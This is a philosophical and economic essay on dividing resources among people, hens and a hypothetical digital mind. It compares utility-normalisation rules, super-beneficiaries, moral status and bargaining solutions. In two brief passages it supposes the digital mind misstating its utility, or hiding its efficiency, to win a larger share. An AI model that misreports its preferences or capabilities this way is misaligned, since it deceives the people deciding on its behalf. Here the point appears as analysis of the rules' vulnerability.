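Other ways of scaling utilities treat the parties just as symmetrically. Sen objected to the zero-one rule because one could just as well set each party's worst option to 0 and the sum of its utilities to 1. With a fixed number of options, this equalises the gap between average and worst utility across parties. The philosopher Andrew Sepielli asked why not equalise the gap between best and average instead. MacAskill and colleagues add two more measures of spread. The table shows the results of all six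 for the example, with *v*/*w* as the weight of the digital mind relative to people.

| What the recipe equalises | *v*/*w* with four plans | Choice | *v*/*w* without *c* | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus average | 0.68 | *a* | 0.51 | *a* |
| Best minus worst (zero-one) | 1.00 | *a* | 1.00 | *a* |
| Standard deviation | 1.17 | *d* | 1.02 | *a* |
| Average difference between two options | 1.31 | *d* | 1.00 | *a* |
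| Average distance from the median | 1.90 | *d* | 1.00 | *a* |
| Average minus worst | 1.90 | *d* | 1.90 | *d* |

### Which options set the scale

The last two columns of the table leave out plan *c*, which both parties rank at the bottom. Nobody would choose *c*, yet without it the variance rule gives *a* 2.23 and *d* 2.17, so people win instead of the digital mind. When *c* is included, the digital mind strongly likes only one of the four plans, while people like two. Without *c*, they like the same plans out of only three, which gives the two parties almost the same spread. The digital mind's faint liking for *a* is then enough to put *a* ahead.

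This deletion doesn't change the zero-one rule's result, but other changes to the list can. Suppose someone adds a plan *e* that people rate at −1 and the digital mind at 0. The rule now has to fit people's ratings from −1 to 1 onto its zero-to-one scale, which halves the gaps between their ratings of the other plans. Plan *a* still scores 1.05, but *d* rises to 1.5 and wins. People lose because the list now includes a plan they would hate. In the same way, anyone who wants to reduce the hens' influence under this rule can add a plan that is especially cruel to them, without intending to adopt it.

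Gonczarowski and Segev (2026) report in *Quantifying Inefficiency* that Arrow called the zero-one sum "extremely unsatisfactory" for this kind of reason. They derive a different scale from six conditions, which include anonymity, a Pareto condition and a form of independence. Each party's unit is the distance between its best and worst results among efficient options and lotteries, meaning those where no party can do better without another doing worse. Adding or deleting a plan like *c* or *e* then changes nothing. In the example, the efficient options run from *a* to *d*. People's range is 1 and the digital mind's is 0.95, so *v*/*w* is 1/0.95, and the two plans tie. With two parties, their favourite efficient options always tie, because each party's favourite is the other's worst. Only a compromise that beats a coin toss between the two favourites can then win, so this scale favours neither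 side but can't settle a conflict that has no such compromise.

MacAskill and colleagues respond to the problem of changing lists by distinguishing narrow from broad normalisation. A narrow rule rescales the utilities separately for each decision, while a broad rule rescales them once, over all the decisions that might arise, weighted by how likely each is. They prefer the broad version, partly because every narrow rule of this kind can recommend circular choices.

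In the running case, if the parties decide between only two plans, every recipe in the table gives each party the same stake. Adding the stakes then amounts to majority voting, which leads back to Condorcet's cycle.

A series of narrow decisions can also hurt everybody. Suppose three parties face three proposals, each of which lowers a different party's utility by 5 and raises that of the other two by 1 each. If the parties vote on the proposals separately, each passes by two to one, and every party ends up 3 worse off on its own scale. Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that variance normalisation has a similar defect as a way to weigh moral theories. Positive weights fixed in advance would prevent this loss, since a weighted sum of three losses would always be negative.

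However, broad normalisation needs a list of possible decisions, and unlike parties may face very different ones. A digital mind might one day choose between running for a million years and never running again. If those options are on its list, they set its scale, and next year's electricity counts for almost nothing. A hen's possible choices span a much smaller range of outcomes, so open ground may cover most of her scale. The broad zero-one rule therefore favours parties with a smaller range of possible outcomes. The hens would need this advantage, because if the list included only farm decisions, the digital mind's electricity could count for as much as their open ground.

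A collaborator on the project was less confident about its results, and writes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison* that in a sense the work failed because the group found no clearly best normalisation. He adds that every normalisation that satisfies the Pareto condition, except dictatorship, is vulnerable to lying. Under the zero-one rule, the digital mind in the example could turn its defeat into a tie between *a*, *b* and *d* by claiming that its utility for *a* was 0 instead of 0.05.

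### The same sum in different units

Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask what would give several parties' utilities a common unit. Their answer is a change that anyone can describe without mentioning preferences and that raises every party's utility by the same amount, wherever they start. If everyone valued money in a simple enough way, giving each party an extra euro would be such a change. Without money, a shift of probability from one outcome to another can serve instead.

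They prove that a planner who relies only on comparisons in such a unit and satisfies independence, strong Pareto and anonymity must add up the utilities. They then apply this result to preferences over lotteries. If the unit is a shift of probability that every party likes, a party's weight is 1 divided by its gain from that shift. Harsanyi's weights are undetermined because one could choose many different shifts. When the prizes are money and all parties agree on the best and worst prize, using a shift of probability from the worst to the best as the unit gives relative utilitarianism.

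The Nash product comes from using a proportional change as the common unit. Suppose all parties agree on the worst outcome, which in the running case is the failure to agree. Doubling the chance of avoiding that outcome doubles each party's expected gain over it. If equal percentage gains count as equal, each party's gain is measured by its logarithm, and adding the logarithms ranks options in the same order as multiplying the gains. For sufficiently varied preferences over lotteries, every common unit is a shift, a proportional change or a mixture of the two.

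In the running case, no shift of probability among the three plans makes all three parties better off, so a common unit of this kind has to involve the no-agreement outcome. The table below uses four such units, each a shift from no agreement to some plan or lottery. Each score is the sum of the parties' gains over no agreement, each divided by that party's gain from the unit.

| Shift from no agreement to | Gain to people, hens, digital mind | Barn | Pasture | Server | Choice |
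|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barn | 5, 1, 4 | 3.00 | 4.15 | 4.45 | Server |
| Server | 1, 2, 9 | 5.94 | 3.83 | 3.00 | Barn |
| Even chance of barn or server | 3, 1.5, 6.5 | 2.95 | 3.13 | 3.05 | Pasture |
| 44% barn, 24% pasture, 32% server (gives zero-one weights) | 3.0, 1.8, 5.4 | 2.97 | 2.90 | 3.12 | Server |

Any of the three plans can win, depending on which unit is used. People would want the unit based on the server plan because they gain least from that plan. A party that gains little from the shared change gets a large weight, since even a small improvement in its position then counts as many units. People would therefore do well to support using the server plan to set the unit while opposing its adoption.

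Caradonna and Raines leave open which unit is right. When several are available, they write, the choice needs further economic or normative grounds. They also don't claim that the resulting numbers match what anyone feels, so a planner who uses them can count gains consistently but has no evidence that a hen's unit of welfare equals a person's. Some groups have no common unit. None can exist if no available change would benefit everyone, which is a serious possibility when very unlike parties share a fixed supply. The framework does help to locate the disagreement between a utilitarian and a defender of the Nash product, who can agree on adding up utilities and still disagree about what counts as an equal gain.

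### Counting the outcomes a party has passed

Another proposal, *Compromise by "Multimatum"* (Echenique and Núñez, 2026), uses no lotteries. It measures how well an outcome suits a party by the share of all possible outcomes that the party ranks no higher, so an outcome in someone's top tenth scores at least 0.9. The proposed compromise between two parties is the outcome that maximises the lower of their two scores. In the design of school admissions, officials commonly report how many pupils get their first, second or third choice, and the paper's measure extends this practice to infinitely many outcomes.

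They also describe a procedure, the "multimatum", that leads to it. One party offers a set of outcomes. The other either chooses from that set or replies with a set at least as large, from which the first party must then choose. Suppose people and the hens, represented by an advocate, have to decide what share of the land becomes pasture. People want as little as possible and the hens as much as possible. If people offer only shares from 0 to 10%, the advocate can reply with 90% to 100%. People do best by offering everything from 0 to 50%, from which the advocate picks 50%. An arbitrator can run this procedure without knowing what either party wants.

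The size of a set depends on a measure that somebody has to choose. If the arbitrator weights the possible shares so that half the total weight falls below 10%, the same reasoning gives the hens 10% of the land instead of 50%. Echenique and Núñez prove more generally that any efficient outcome that is neither party's favourite is the compromise under some measure. They acknowledge that they have not solved the ethical problems of comparing utilities. Their method also applies only to two parties and, like the Borda count, does not account for how much better one outcome is than the next.

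### Is the zero-one rule the only real comparison?

Most defenders of the zero-one rule present it as fair. The philosopher Daniel Hausman argued in 1995 that it is the only possible way to compare preference satisfaction, but that it is unfair. He was arguing against the view that a being's welfare consists in getting what it prefers.

Hausman asked what it could mean for one party's preferences to be better satisfied than another's. If utility only records where an outcome stands in a party's ranking, then two parties who both get their worst outcome have no preferences satisfied, so neither is worse off than the other in that respect. Likewise, two parties who both get their best outcome are equally satisfied. For preferences whose strength has an upper and a lower limit, this fixes both ends of each scale, and the zero-one rule follows. Hausman meant each party's ranking of everything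 it can conceive of, not just the options in one decision.

The consequences look wrong to most people. A hen at the top of her ranking would be as well off as a person or a digital mind at the top of theirs, however rich or poor their lives. People who can imagine greater bliss would count as worse off than people who can't, since the same life would lie further from the top of their scale. Hausman concluded that the theory of welfare is at fault. He argued that if a theory allows only one comparison between individuals, and that comparison is ethically unacceptable, one should give up the theory.

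Ruth Weintraub rejected two steps of this argument in her reply, *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (1996). She thinks Hausman fails to show that the zero-one rule is the only correct one. She also objects that his test for theories of welfare, if sound, would count against other plausible theories. For example, suppose welfare consists of pleasure. There is no agreed way to compare a hen's pleasure with a digital mind's either, and it would be odd to conclude from this alone that pleasure has nothing to do with how well a hen's life goes.

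MacAskill and colleagues also deny that the zero-one rule is unique, since they can state several others. This is not a sufficient reply to Hausman, who could grant that other formulas exist and ask whether they compare satisfaction. In the four-plan example, the variance rule puts the digital mind's best plan 2.35 units above its worst and people's best plan 2 units above theirs. If these units measured satisfaction, a completely satisfied digital mind would have gained more satisfaction than completely satisfied people, which is the kind of claim Hausman finds meaningless. The variance rule makes better sense as a way to share out influence. But then a high score for the digital mind is not evidence that it is well off, and a utilitarian who wants to maximise welfare has no reason to add such scores.

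### Should a thermostat have an equal say?

Shulman and Bostrom worry that methods for giving each party an equal say may give a minimal system, such as a digital thermostat, the same weight as a psychologically complex mind, because they use only the structure of preferences. These methods also ignore the emotions people normally use to judge how strongly someone wants something. Another objection is that powerful parties may refuse to cooperate if they get no more weight than powerless ones. Basing weights on bargaining strength would answer that objection, but Shulman and Bostrom think this comes dangerously close to "might makes right".

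Suppose a thermostat prefers a room temperature of 20 degrees to any other and cares about nothing else. The zero-one rule then gives it a stake of 1 in the setting. A person who would like 22 degrees may care about this only one hundredth as much as she cares about the difference between the best and worst lives she can imagine, so her stake is 0.01. On a scale this broad, the thermostat outweighs 99 people like her. The variance rule gives it even more weight if the room is rarely at 20 degrees.

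A natural answer is to decide first who has standing. A thermostat has no experiences and, on most views, nothing can go well or badly for it, so it should not be among the parties. Democracies similarly exclude young children from voting, then give every adult one vote, however complex the adult's mind is. On this view, the objection is mistaken because who counts is a separate question from how much each party's preferences count.

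This deals with the thermostat but not with the underlying problem. If the simplest digital mind that passes the test for standing, whatever the test is, wished only for its room to be at 20 degrees, it would still outweigh the same 99 people. The comparison with voting doesn't help much. One vote each seems fair partly because adult humans are fairly similar in what they can want and suffer, and the beings that pass a test for standing may not be.

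The test also has to give a yes or a no. If the hens pass, a flock counted as one party gets exactly the same say as people, and if they fail, it gets none. The test therefore can't reflect the view that hens matter, but less than people do. Someone who is 70% sure that hens matter might multiply the hens' utilities by 0.7, but this already departs from an equal say.

The philosopher Shelly Kagan offers a way to express such beliefs. As Shulman and Bostrom describe his view, the weight of an interest should depend on the moral status of the being that has it, which depends on that being's psychological capacities. Multiplying each party's normalised utility by its degree of status would give the thermostat nothing, the simple digital mind very little and the hens something in between. The weights would come from a theory about minds, which the parties' preferences could not supply. Kagan's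 theory also does not cap moral status at the human level, so a digital mind with greater capacities than ours could claim more weight than a person.

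## Who gains when one party turns resources into welfare far more efficiently?

Suppose now that the parties have agreed on a common scale, so that a unit of welfare means the same for people, hens and the digital mind. They can still differ in how much welfare they get from the same resources. The sum, the product and the minimum each respond differently to that difference.

### One unit of energy

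People and the digital mind have one unit of energy to share. Each party's welfare is proportional to the energy it receives, and the whole unit would give the digital mind 10 units of welfare or people 1. If the digital mind receives a share *e*, its welfare is 10*e* and people's is 1 − *e*. If they fail to agree, each gets zero welfare, which is the disagreement point.

The sum of the two welfare levels is 10*e* + (1 − *e*), or 1 + 9*e*, which grows as the digital mind gets more energy. Their product, 10*e*(1 − *e*), is largest when *e* is 1/2. The smaller of the two is largest when 10*e* equals 1 − *e*, which happens when *e* is 1/11.

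| Rule | Digital mind's energy | Digital mind's welfare | People's welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 1 | 10 | 0 |
| Product | 1/2 | 5 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | 1/11 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

If the digital mind is *k* times as efficient as people, for any *k* above 1, maximising the sum of welfare still gives it all the energy, maximising the product still gives it half, and maximising the minimum gives it 1/(1 + *k*). Its greater efficiency therefore gets it more energy under the sum, makes no difference under the product, and gets it less under the minimum.

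Measured by welfare, the digital mind does better under the minimum rule than this suggests. If both parties were equally efficient, the product rule and the minimum rule would both give each party 0.5 units of welfare. When the digital mind becomes ten times as efficient, the product rule raises its welfare to 5 and leaves people's at 0.5, so it keeps the whole benefit. The minimum rule raises both to 0.91, which gives people a reason to welcome the digital mind's efficiency. However, it also gives the digital mind a reason to hide that efficiency. If it appeared only as efficient as people, it would get half the energy and 5 units of welfare instead of 0.91.

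Many philosophers want a rule between the sum and the minimum. Nebel and Stefansson, in *Calibration dilemmas in the ethics of distribution*, describe the sum as giving no priority to the worse off, and leximin as seeming to give them too much. Prioritarianism is a family of compromises in which extra welfare counts for less the better off its recipient already is. In a common version, a small gain to a party at welfare level *w* counts in proportion to 1/*wᵖ*, where *p* is the strength of the priority. A little calculus then gives the division of energy:

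digital mind's share ÷ people's share = *k*^((1 − *p*)/*p*)

| Strength of priority, *p* | Digital mind's share when *k* = 10 |
|---|---|
| Close to 0 (the sum) | 100% |
| 0.5 | 91% |
| 1 (the product) | 50% |
| 2 | 24% |
| Very large (the minimum) | 9% |

The more efficient party gets more of the energy when *p* is below 1 and less when *p* is above 1. Under the product rule, where *p* equals 1, efficiency doesn't affect the split. So a moderate priority for the worse off may not help them much. With *p* at 0.5, the digital mind ends up with 9.1 units of welfare and people with 0.09.

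All these divisions treat the energy as a common pool. According to T. R. Edward, Arrow noticed in 1973 that Rawls and the theories he argued against all make this assumption, even about personal skills. Some of those theories then assign more goods "to those capable of using them". Someone who thinks that people own the energy will object to dividing it this way, whatever the formula.

### The utility monster and the disabled person

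In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a utility monster, a being that always gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Because utilitarianism maximizes total welfare, it seems to require sacrificing everyone to the monster, which Nozick thought unacceptable. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times as worth living as the best human lives. He added that a very large population, which is easy to imagine, raises a similar problem.

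Sen (1979), in *Equality of What?*, made a related objection that doesn't depend on a utility monster. He compared a disabled person with a "pleasure-wizard" who gets twice as much utility from any given income. Suppose they share an income of 100, and the wizard's utility is the square root of his income, while the disabled person's is half the square root of his own. Equal incomes would give the wizard a utility of 7.1 and the disabled person 3.5. The sum is largest when the wizard gets 80 and the disabled person 20, for utilities of 8.9 and 2.2. The disabled person, who already gets less utility from any given income, then also has less income. The minimum rule reverses the incomes, giving the disabled person 80 and the wizard 20.

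Rawls's difference principle compares primary goods, so it gives the disabled person neither more nor less because of his disability. Sen found this hard to accept. He thought advantage lies in what goods do for a person, and that Rawls had mistaken the goods themselves for advantage. The product rule also gives each of them 50, but for a different reason. It ignores how efficiently each person turns resources into welfare, so it ignores this kind of disability too.

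Sen limited his claim in two ways that matter for hens. Maximising the sum disfavours the disabled person only if he gains less than the wizard from the next unit of income. A badly off party may gain more from that unit, in which case maximising the sum gives it to that party. A caged hen might gain a great deal from her first extra square metre even if she could never make much use of a field. Sen also didn't claim that the worst off should always win. Giving some weight to how badly off a party is, beyond how much it would gain, is enough to depart from maximising the sum.

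Utilitarians reply that equal treatment requires maximizing the sum of welfare. Moving energy from the digital mind to people treats a unit of its welfare as worth less than a tenth of a unit of theirs. Harsanyi accused his opponents of "unfair discrimination" between the equally urgent needs of different people, and the philosopher Richard Hare argued that giving equal weight to equal interests leads to utilitarianism. Sen answered that equal weight can mean either giving the same importance to the next unit of welfare whoever gets it, or trying to serve everyone's interests equally well overall. If everyone has the same utility function, both approaches divide a fixed cake equally, a coincidence that Sen called "egalitarianism by serendipity". When the parties differ, the approaches conflict, and the principle of equal weight doesn't settle which to follow. Sen's answer seems right, since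 maximizing the sum and maximizing the minimum both satisfy anonymity.

### The party that gains almost nothing

The minimum rule has the opposite problem. Suppose people and hens divide one unit of land. With no land, people have a welfare of 0 and the hens have −1. Getting all the land would raise people's welfare by 1 but the hens' by only 0.01. The hens are worse off than people under every division, so the minimum rule gives them all the land, even though people would gain 100 times as much welfare from it.

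Sen, too, objected that leximin ignores how much anyone loses. It ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above both 4 and 1 and 10 and 1. It also ignores how many people lose, and would override a billion people for the sake of one who is worse off. Leximin can't be confined to cases where two parties are in conflict and everyone else is indifferent if the rule must also satisfy universal domain and independence. Sen had proved that any such rule has to follow leximin in every other case too.

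Prioritarian rules count the number of losers, but as *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off* points out, they let trivial benefits to enough well-off people outweigh a significant benefit to the worst-off person. The paper argues that this is hard to avoid without giving the worst off absolute priority. Another alternative is to bring everyone up to a sufficient level and ignore trivial benefits to anyone above it. *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* objects that once most people have reached that level, harder and harder cases use up whatever resources remain.

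A party may need more resources to reach a given level of welfare because of expensive tastes as well as disability. Leximin also gives more to people who need champagne and caviar to reach the utility others get from a sandwich and beer. Rawls's use of primary goods avoids this, and he justified it by holding people responsible for their own ends. That justification is reasonable for an adult with expensive tastes, but it doesn't extend to a hen, which can't be asked to take responsibility for its ends.

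Sen's last case is a problem for both the sum and the minimum rules. A disabled person may be no worse off in utility than anyone else because he is cheerful by nature or has learned to expect little. The minimum rule then gives him nothing extra, although he still can't do what others can. Sen proposed comparing people's basic capabilities instead, such as their ability to move about. Hens bred to be content in cages would likewise lose their claim to open ground under the minimum rule.

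### How a digital mind could become a super-beneficiary

Shulman and Bostrom think engineers may one day build something like Nozick's utility monster. They find his term offensive and instead use "super-beneficiary" for a being "superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They list nine varied routes to creating one, including rapid copying, and argue that with so many routes, at least one is likely to work.

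- Cost of living: digital minds need no food, housing or medicine. If the energy that sustains one human for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, it would buy 120 months of digital life instead of one month of human life.
- Speed: computer chips switch millions of times faster than neurons fire, so a digital mind might live through thousands of subjective years in one calendar year.
- Hedonic range: an animal can lose all its chances of reproducing in a few moments in a fire, but no single meal can gain it as much. Evolution may therefore have made the worst pains more intense than the best pleasures. Engineers could build minds without that imbalance, perhaps with pleasures beyond anything a human brain can feel.
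- Easily met preferences: if welfare consists in getting what one wants, a designer could create a mind that wants only that someone press a particular red button once, or that at least fourteen stars exist.

These routes have different effects on how a rule divides resources. Nozick's monster always gains from more resources, but a mind that needs few may not. Suppose the digital mind's welfare rises steadily to 10 as its share of the energy rises to 5%, and then stops rising. Maximizing either the sum or the product of welfare gives it 5% and leaves people the other 95%, while maximizing the minimum gives it about 0.5%. Such a mind threatens people's share only if someone makes a great many of them. Greater speed or a wider hedonic range comes closer to Nozick's case, because the same mind can keep using more resources. Shulman and Bostrom expect the gains from speed to be nearly proportional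 to the hardware at first, and to become more expensive as speeds approach the limits of the technology.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a forum post, criticises the list for conflating these cases. It argues that large numbers of digital minds would be no evidence that they will use resources more efficiently, individually or collectively. The post also finds little evidence in the paper that digital minds will be cheaper to run than humans. Its author doubts that the maximum intensity of pleasure can differ between conscious beings. It is hard to explain what makes one being's pleasure more intense than another's, and the author thinks one of the best candidate explanations implies the same maximum for every mind that can feel pleasure. A commenter responds with a thought experiment in which someone copies a human brain digitally and then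 makes a series of changes, each designed to strengthen its experiences. This makes it plausible to compare the altered copy with the original brain, but it covers only digital minds that resemble humans.

### Dividing resources between humans and super-beneficiaries

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies. Policy A gives all resources to humans, policy B gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and policy C gives 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. A utilitarian who wants the greatest total welfare should find C about 99.99% as good as B. Ordinary humans might find C more than 90% as good as A, because an economy of digital minds would be so rich that even a tiny share would make them wealthy. Shulman and Bostrom therefore find it attractive to make C more likely at the expense of both A and B.

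Among the three policies, maximizing the product or the minimum of the two sides' welfare selects C, since A and B each leave one side with nothing. Maximizing the sum can favour B. If human welfare is 1 under A, 0.9 under C and 0 under B, the sum is higher under B than under C whenever super-beneficiaries with all the resources would have more than 9,000 times the welfare that humans have under A. A utilitarian's loss from accepting C looks small only as a percentage of her favourite outcome. Measuring each side's result against its own best outcome is close to the zero-one rule, so the case for C depends on a way of scaling that a strict utilitarian rejects. Shulman and Bostrom recommend C as a hedge against moral error and a way to avoid conflict, so their argument doesn't rely on the sum.

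The figure of 90% is also uncertain. According to the forum post, the paper doesn't explain the figure, which presumably assumes sharply diminishing returns to wealth. But Bostrom suggested in an earlier paper that future humans might find expensive new ways to raise their welfare. If human welfare were proportional to resources, C would be worth only 0.01% as much to humans as A. None of the three policies gives hens a share, so under C they would depend on what humans spared from their 0.01% of resources.

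A universal basic income raises the same conflict. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if digital minds multiply and have an equal claim to it, an equal payment would fall below what a human needs to survive. A payment aimed at equal benefits would go to the recipients who are cheapest to support, since the money that gives a human one more day might give a digital mind a year. The forum post replies that states already pay disability benefits without treating other citizens unfairly, so they could pay humans more because humans need more.

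On this view, humans are in the position of Sen's disabled person and can claim a larger share of resources without claiming to matter more. Shulman and Bostrom draw a similar comparison with minorities that are expensive to protect, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British royal family. But supporting humans could mean giving up a great deal of digital life. At the rate in their cost-of-living example, the energy for one year of human life could support 120 years of digital life. Few states spend at close to that ratio on disability, so the analogy supports a larger share for humans without showing how much larger it should be.

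### Strength of interest and moral status

A super-beneficiary has a strong claim because it has so much welfare at stake. Shulman and Bostrom call a being with superhuman moral status a super-patient, and each unit of its welfare counts for more. *Comparisons of Capacity for Welfare and Moral Status Across Species* combines the two ideas in "status-adjusted welfare", a party's welfare weighted by its moral status.

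In *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, Kagan defends graded status against what he calls unitarianism, the view that similar harms and benefits count equally whoever experiences them. A unitarian can still rescue a person before a mouse, because the person has more to lose. Kagan argues that the features that give a being moral standing, such as its psychological capacities, come in degrees, and that beings with more of these features should count for more unless something prevents it. He accepts that there could be "superior beings" who would rank above people, though he finds the possibility humbling.

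Others hold that humans already have full moral status, which nothing can exceed. Kagan considers a view of this kind because it would make all ordinary adults equal despite their differing capacities. On this view, status rises with capacity up to the normal human range, stays level within it, and perhaps rises again above it. He objects that it is hard to see why small differences should matter everywhere except in the range where humans happen to fall.

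The effect of status on the 10-to-1 split depends on how it enters each formula. Under the sum, we multiply each party's welfare by its status. Under the minimum, we divide instead, because multiplying would make a higher-status party look better off and reduce its share. Doubling the digital mind's status, for example, would cut its share from 1/11 to 1/21. Under the product, multiplying by status wouldn't change the split, so we raise each party's gain to the power of its status. The table gives the digital mind's share of the energy when people's status is 1.

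| Digital mind's status | Sum | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/20 | 0 | 1/21 | 1/201 |
| 1 (unitarianism, or the ceiling) | 1 | 1/2 | 1/11 |
| 2 | 1 | 2/3 | 1/6 |
| 10 | 1 | 10/11 | 1/2 |

Capping the digital mind's status at the human level protects people under the product and the minimum, but not under the sum. Under the sum, the digital mind gets all the energy even at a status of 1, because it is ten times as efficient. People would keep the energy only if its status were less than a tenth of theirs. Someone who accepts the sum and wants to limit super-beneficiaries therefore needs a reason to give them far lower status than humans.

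Grading moral status may also count the same facts twice. Nicolas Delon objects that a being's capacity for welfare already affects how much it has at stake, and so should not also affect how much its interests count. If a rich emotional life makes the digital mind ten times as efficient at turning energy into welfare and also doubles its status, each unit of energy it gets counts twenty times as much. A defender can avoid this by basing status on something that doesn't increase welfare, but would then have to show that it matters morally.

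Kagan expects only about half a dozen levels of status, with perhaps a few more if superior beings ever appear, because people are bad at applying finer distinctions. A digital mind slightly more capable than a human would then share the human level, but its weight would jump once it was capable enough for the next one. Kagan would normally assign animals to levels by species or broader group. As a tentative example, he puts most birds with fish and reptiles, below cows and well below pigs. He insists that this doesn't excuse humans' current treatment of animals, which he calls a "moral horror". Sorting by kind would work less well for digital minds because, as Shulman and Bostrom note, some may differ from one another more than a human differs from a cat.

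### What experts expected in 2025

Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including researchers on digital minds and AI, philosophers and professional forecasters. Supposing that someone creates the first digital mind by 2040, using machine learning, respondents estimated what share of all digital minds' welfare, ten years later, would belong to minds with more than 1,000 times a typical human's capacity for welfare. The most common answer was 0%, the median was 7.5% and the mean was 23.1%.

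Sceptics thought that ten years was too short, that companies would have little reason to build such minds, or that welfare would grow more slowly than computing power. Some doubted that "1,000 times" a human's welfare meant anything. Others answered that faster hardware would be enough, or that utilitarians might build such minds on purpose. Even a few super-beneficiaries might account for most of the total, which helps to explain the gap between the median and the mean.

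Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. They also asked how much welfare a mind can have, whereas Shulman and Bostrom's definition concerns how much it gets from each unit of resources. A mind with 2,000 times a human's capacity that used 2,000 times the energy would count as a super-beneficiary in the survey, but would be no more efficient than a person. The digital mind in the 10-to-1 split might fall far short of the survey's threshold and still receive all the energy if the rule maximizes total welfare. The respondents' median estimates also implied that digital minds could together match the welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of the first one. If super-beneficiaries contribute as little as most respondents expected, nearly all of that capacity would have to come from large numbers of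 more ordinary digital minds.

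## Who gains from what happens if no agreement is reached?

The 10-to-1 split assumed that people and the digital mind would each get nothing without an agreement. Few real parties start out equal in this way. If the talks over land and energy fail, people still live tolerably, while the hens stay in cages and the digital mind runs on leftover power. Bargaining rules measure every gain from this no-deal outcome, called the disagreement point, so what a party would have without a deal affects what it gets from one.

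### Three bargaining rules

Nash's product rule has two well-known rivals. The economists Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed one in 1975, and Kalai proposed the other, the egalitarian rule, in 1977. The formulas below are for two parties, and *bᵢ* is the most that party *i* could get from an agreement that leaves the other party no worse off than it would be with no agreement.

| Rule | Agreement it picks | Scale invariance | Independence | Monotonicity |
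|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | Largest (*u₁* − *d₁*) × (*u₂* − *d₂*) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | Largest gains with (*u₁* − *d₁*)/(*b₁* − *d₁*) = (*u₂* − *d₂*)/(*b₂* − *d₂*) | Yes | No | In part |
| Egalitarian | Largest gains with *u₁* − *d₁* = *u₂* − *d₂* | No | Yes | Yes |

All three rules treat the parties symmetrically, and none picks an agreement when another would make both parties better off. The last three columns show where they differ. Scale invariance means that changing the zero or the unit of one party's utility function doesn't change the agreement. Independence, in Nash's sense rather than Arrow's, means that removing agreements the parties would not have chosen doesn't change the agreement either. Monotonicity means that neither party ends up worse off when more agreements become available. No symmetrical rule can have all three properties, because Nash proved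 that his is the only one with the first two.

Suppose people and hens divide 100 units of land. Each unit adds one unit of welfare to whoever gets it, and neither party gets any land without an agreement. The Nash, egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky rules all give each party 50 units. Now suppose the hens can use at most 50 units. This removes only agreements that give the hens more than 50, so the Nash and egalitarian rules still give each party 50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives each party the same fraction of the most it could gain. People could gain 100 and the hens only 50, so people get 66.7 and the hens get 33.3. A party that can use more resources does better under this rule than under Nash's, so it would favor a super-beneficiary bargaining with creatures that need little.

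A different problem with Nash's rule is that it can leave a party worse off when that party's options improve. Suppose one plan gives people 100 and the hens 0, another does the reverse, and a compromise gives each 75. The parties can also choose lotteries between plans, and Nash's rule picks the compromise. Then someone designs a better barn, which gives people 100 and the hens 70. Whatever level of welfare people insist on, the hens can now have at least as much as before. But Nash's rule switches to the new barn, because its product is 7,000 against 5,625 for the compromise, and the hens drop from 75 to 70. The other two rules choose a lottery between the new barn and the hens' favourite plan, which gives each party about 77. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule guarantees that new agreements leave neither party worse off only when they don't change either party's best possible outcome, as is the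 case here.

Binmore (1988), in *Social Contract II*, sees no fault in Nash's rule on this point. He treats a bargaining rule as a prediction about a particular kind of negotiation, and argues that the most natural models of negotiation lead to Nash's rule. Hervé Moulin designed a game that leads to the Kalai–Smorodinsky agreement, but its players bid for the right to make a proposal, and a referee then runs a lottery. Binmore asks who would organise such a game and what would make the players obey its rules. His argument is a good one if the question is how two companies will settle a dispute. It matters less to an arbitrator who decides on behalf of hens, since no negotiation takes place. It would be odd to call a rule fair to hens if it makes them worse off because barns have improved.

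The egalitarian rule has neither problem, but it needs a common scale for the parties' gains. In the 10-to-1 split, it gives the digital mind 1/11 of the energy, while the other two rules give it half.

### How unequal starting points carry over

Suppose again that people and hens divide 100 units of welfare, and that one party's gain is always the other's equal loss. Their disagreement utilities now differ, and the hens' welfare can fall below zero. All three rules first give each party what it would have had anyway and then split the rest equally, so people get:

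(100 + people's disagreement utility − hens' disagreement utility) / 2

| People without agreement | Hens without agreement | People's result | Hens' result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| 40 | 0 | 70 | 30 |
| 40 | −20 | 80 | 20 |
| 40 | −60 | 100 | 0 |

In the last row, each party gains 60 from the agreement, so it is an even bargain under all three rules. But the hens, who suffer most without a deal, also end up with the least under it. Each extra unit of suffering in the cages lowers the hens' utility under the agreement by half a unit and raises people's by the same amount. People could therefore gain by making the cages worse before the talks begin. Conversely, a law that improved the cages enough to raise the hens' disagreement utility from −60 to −20 would give them 20 under the agreement instead of 0, even if the agreement then emptied every cage.

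A law could instead forbid any agreement that leaves the hens below zero. This would change nothing in the last row under Nash's rule or the egalitarian rule, because the hens already get 0. Under the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, the hens would get 20 and people 80. The most people could get would fall to 100, a gain of 60, while the hens could still get up to 60, a gain of 120. The rule would give each party two thirds of its largest possible gain.

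The sum rule doesn't use a disagreement point. In this example every division adds up to 100, so the sum rule ranks them all equally.

### What counts as having no agreement?

These formulas work only once someone has decided what "no agreement" means. Binmore distinguishes two meanings, using a wage negotiation as his example. An impasse is what both sides get while they are still arguing, as during a strike. An exit is what they get if one side leaves for good. In his preferred model, where the parties take turns making offers, the impasse is the right disagreement point. The exit matters only if a party would do better by leaving than by accepting the deal.

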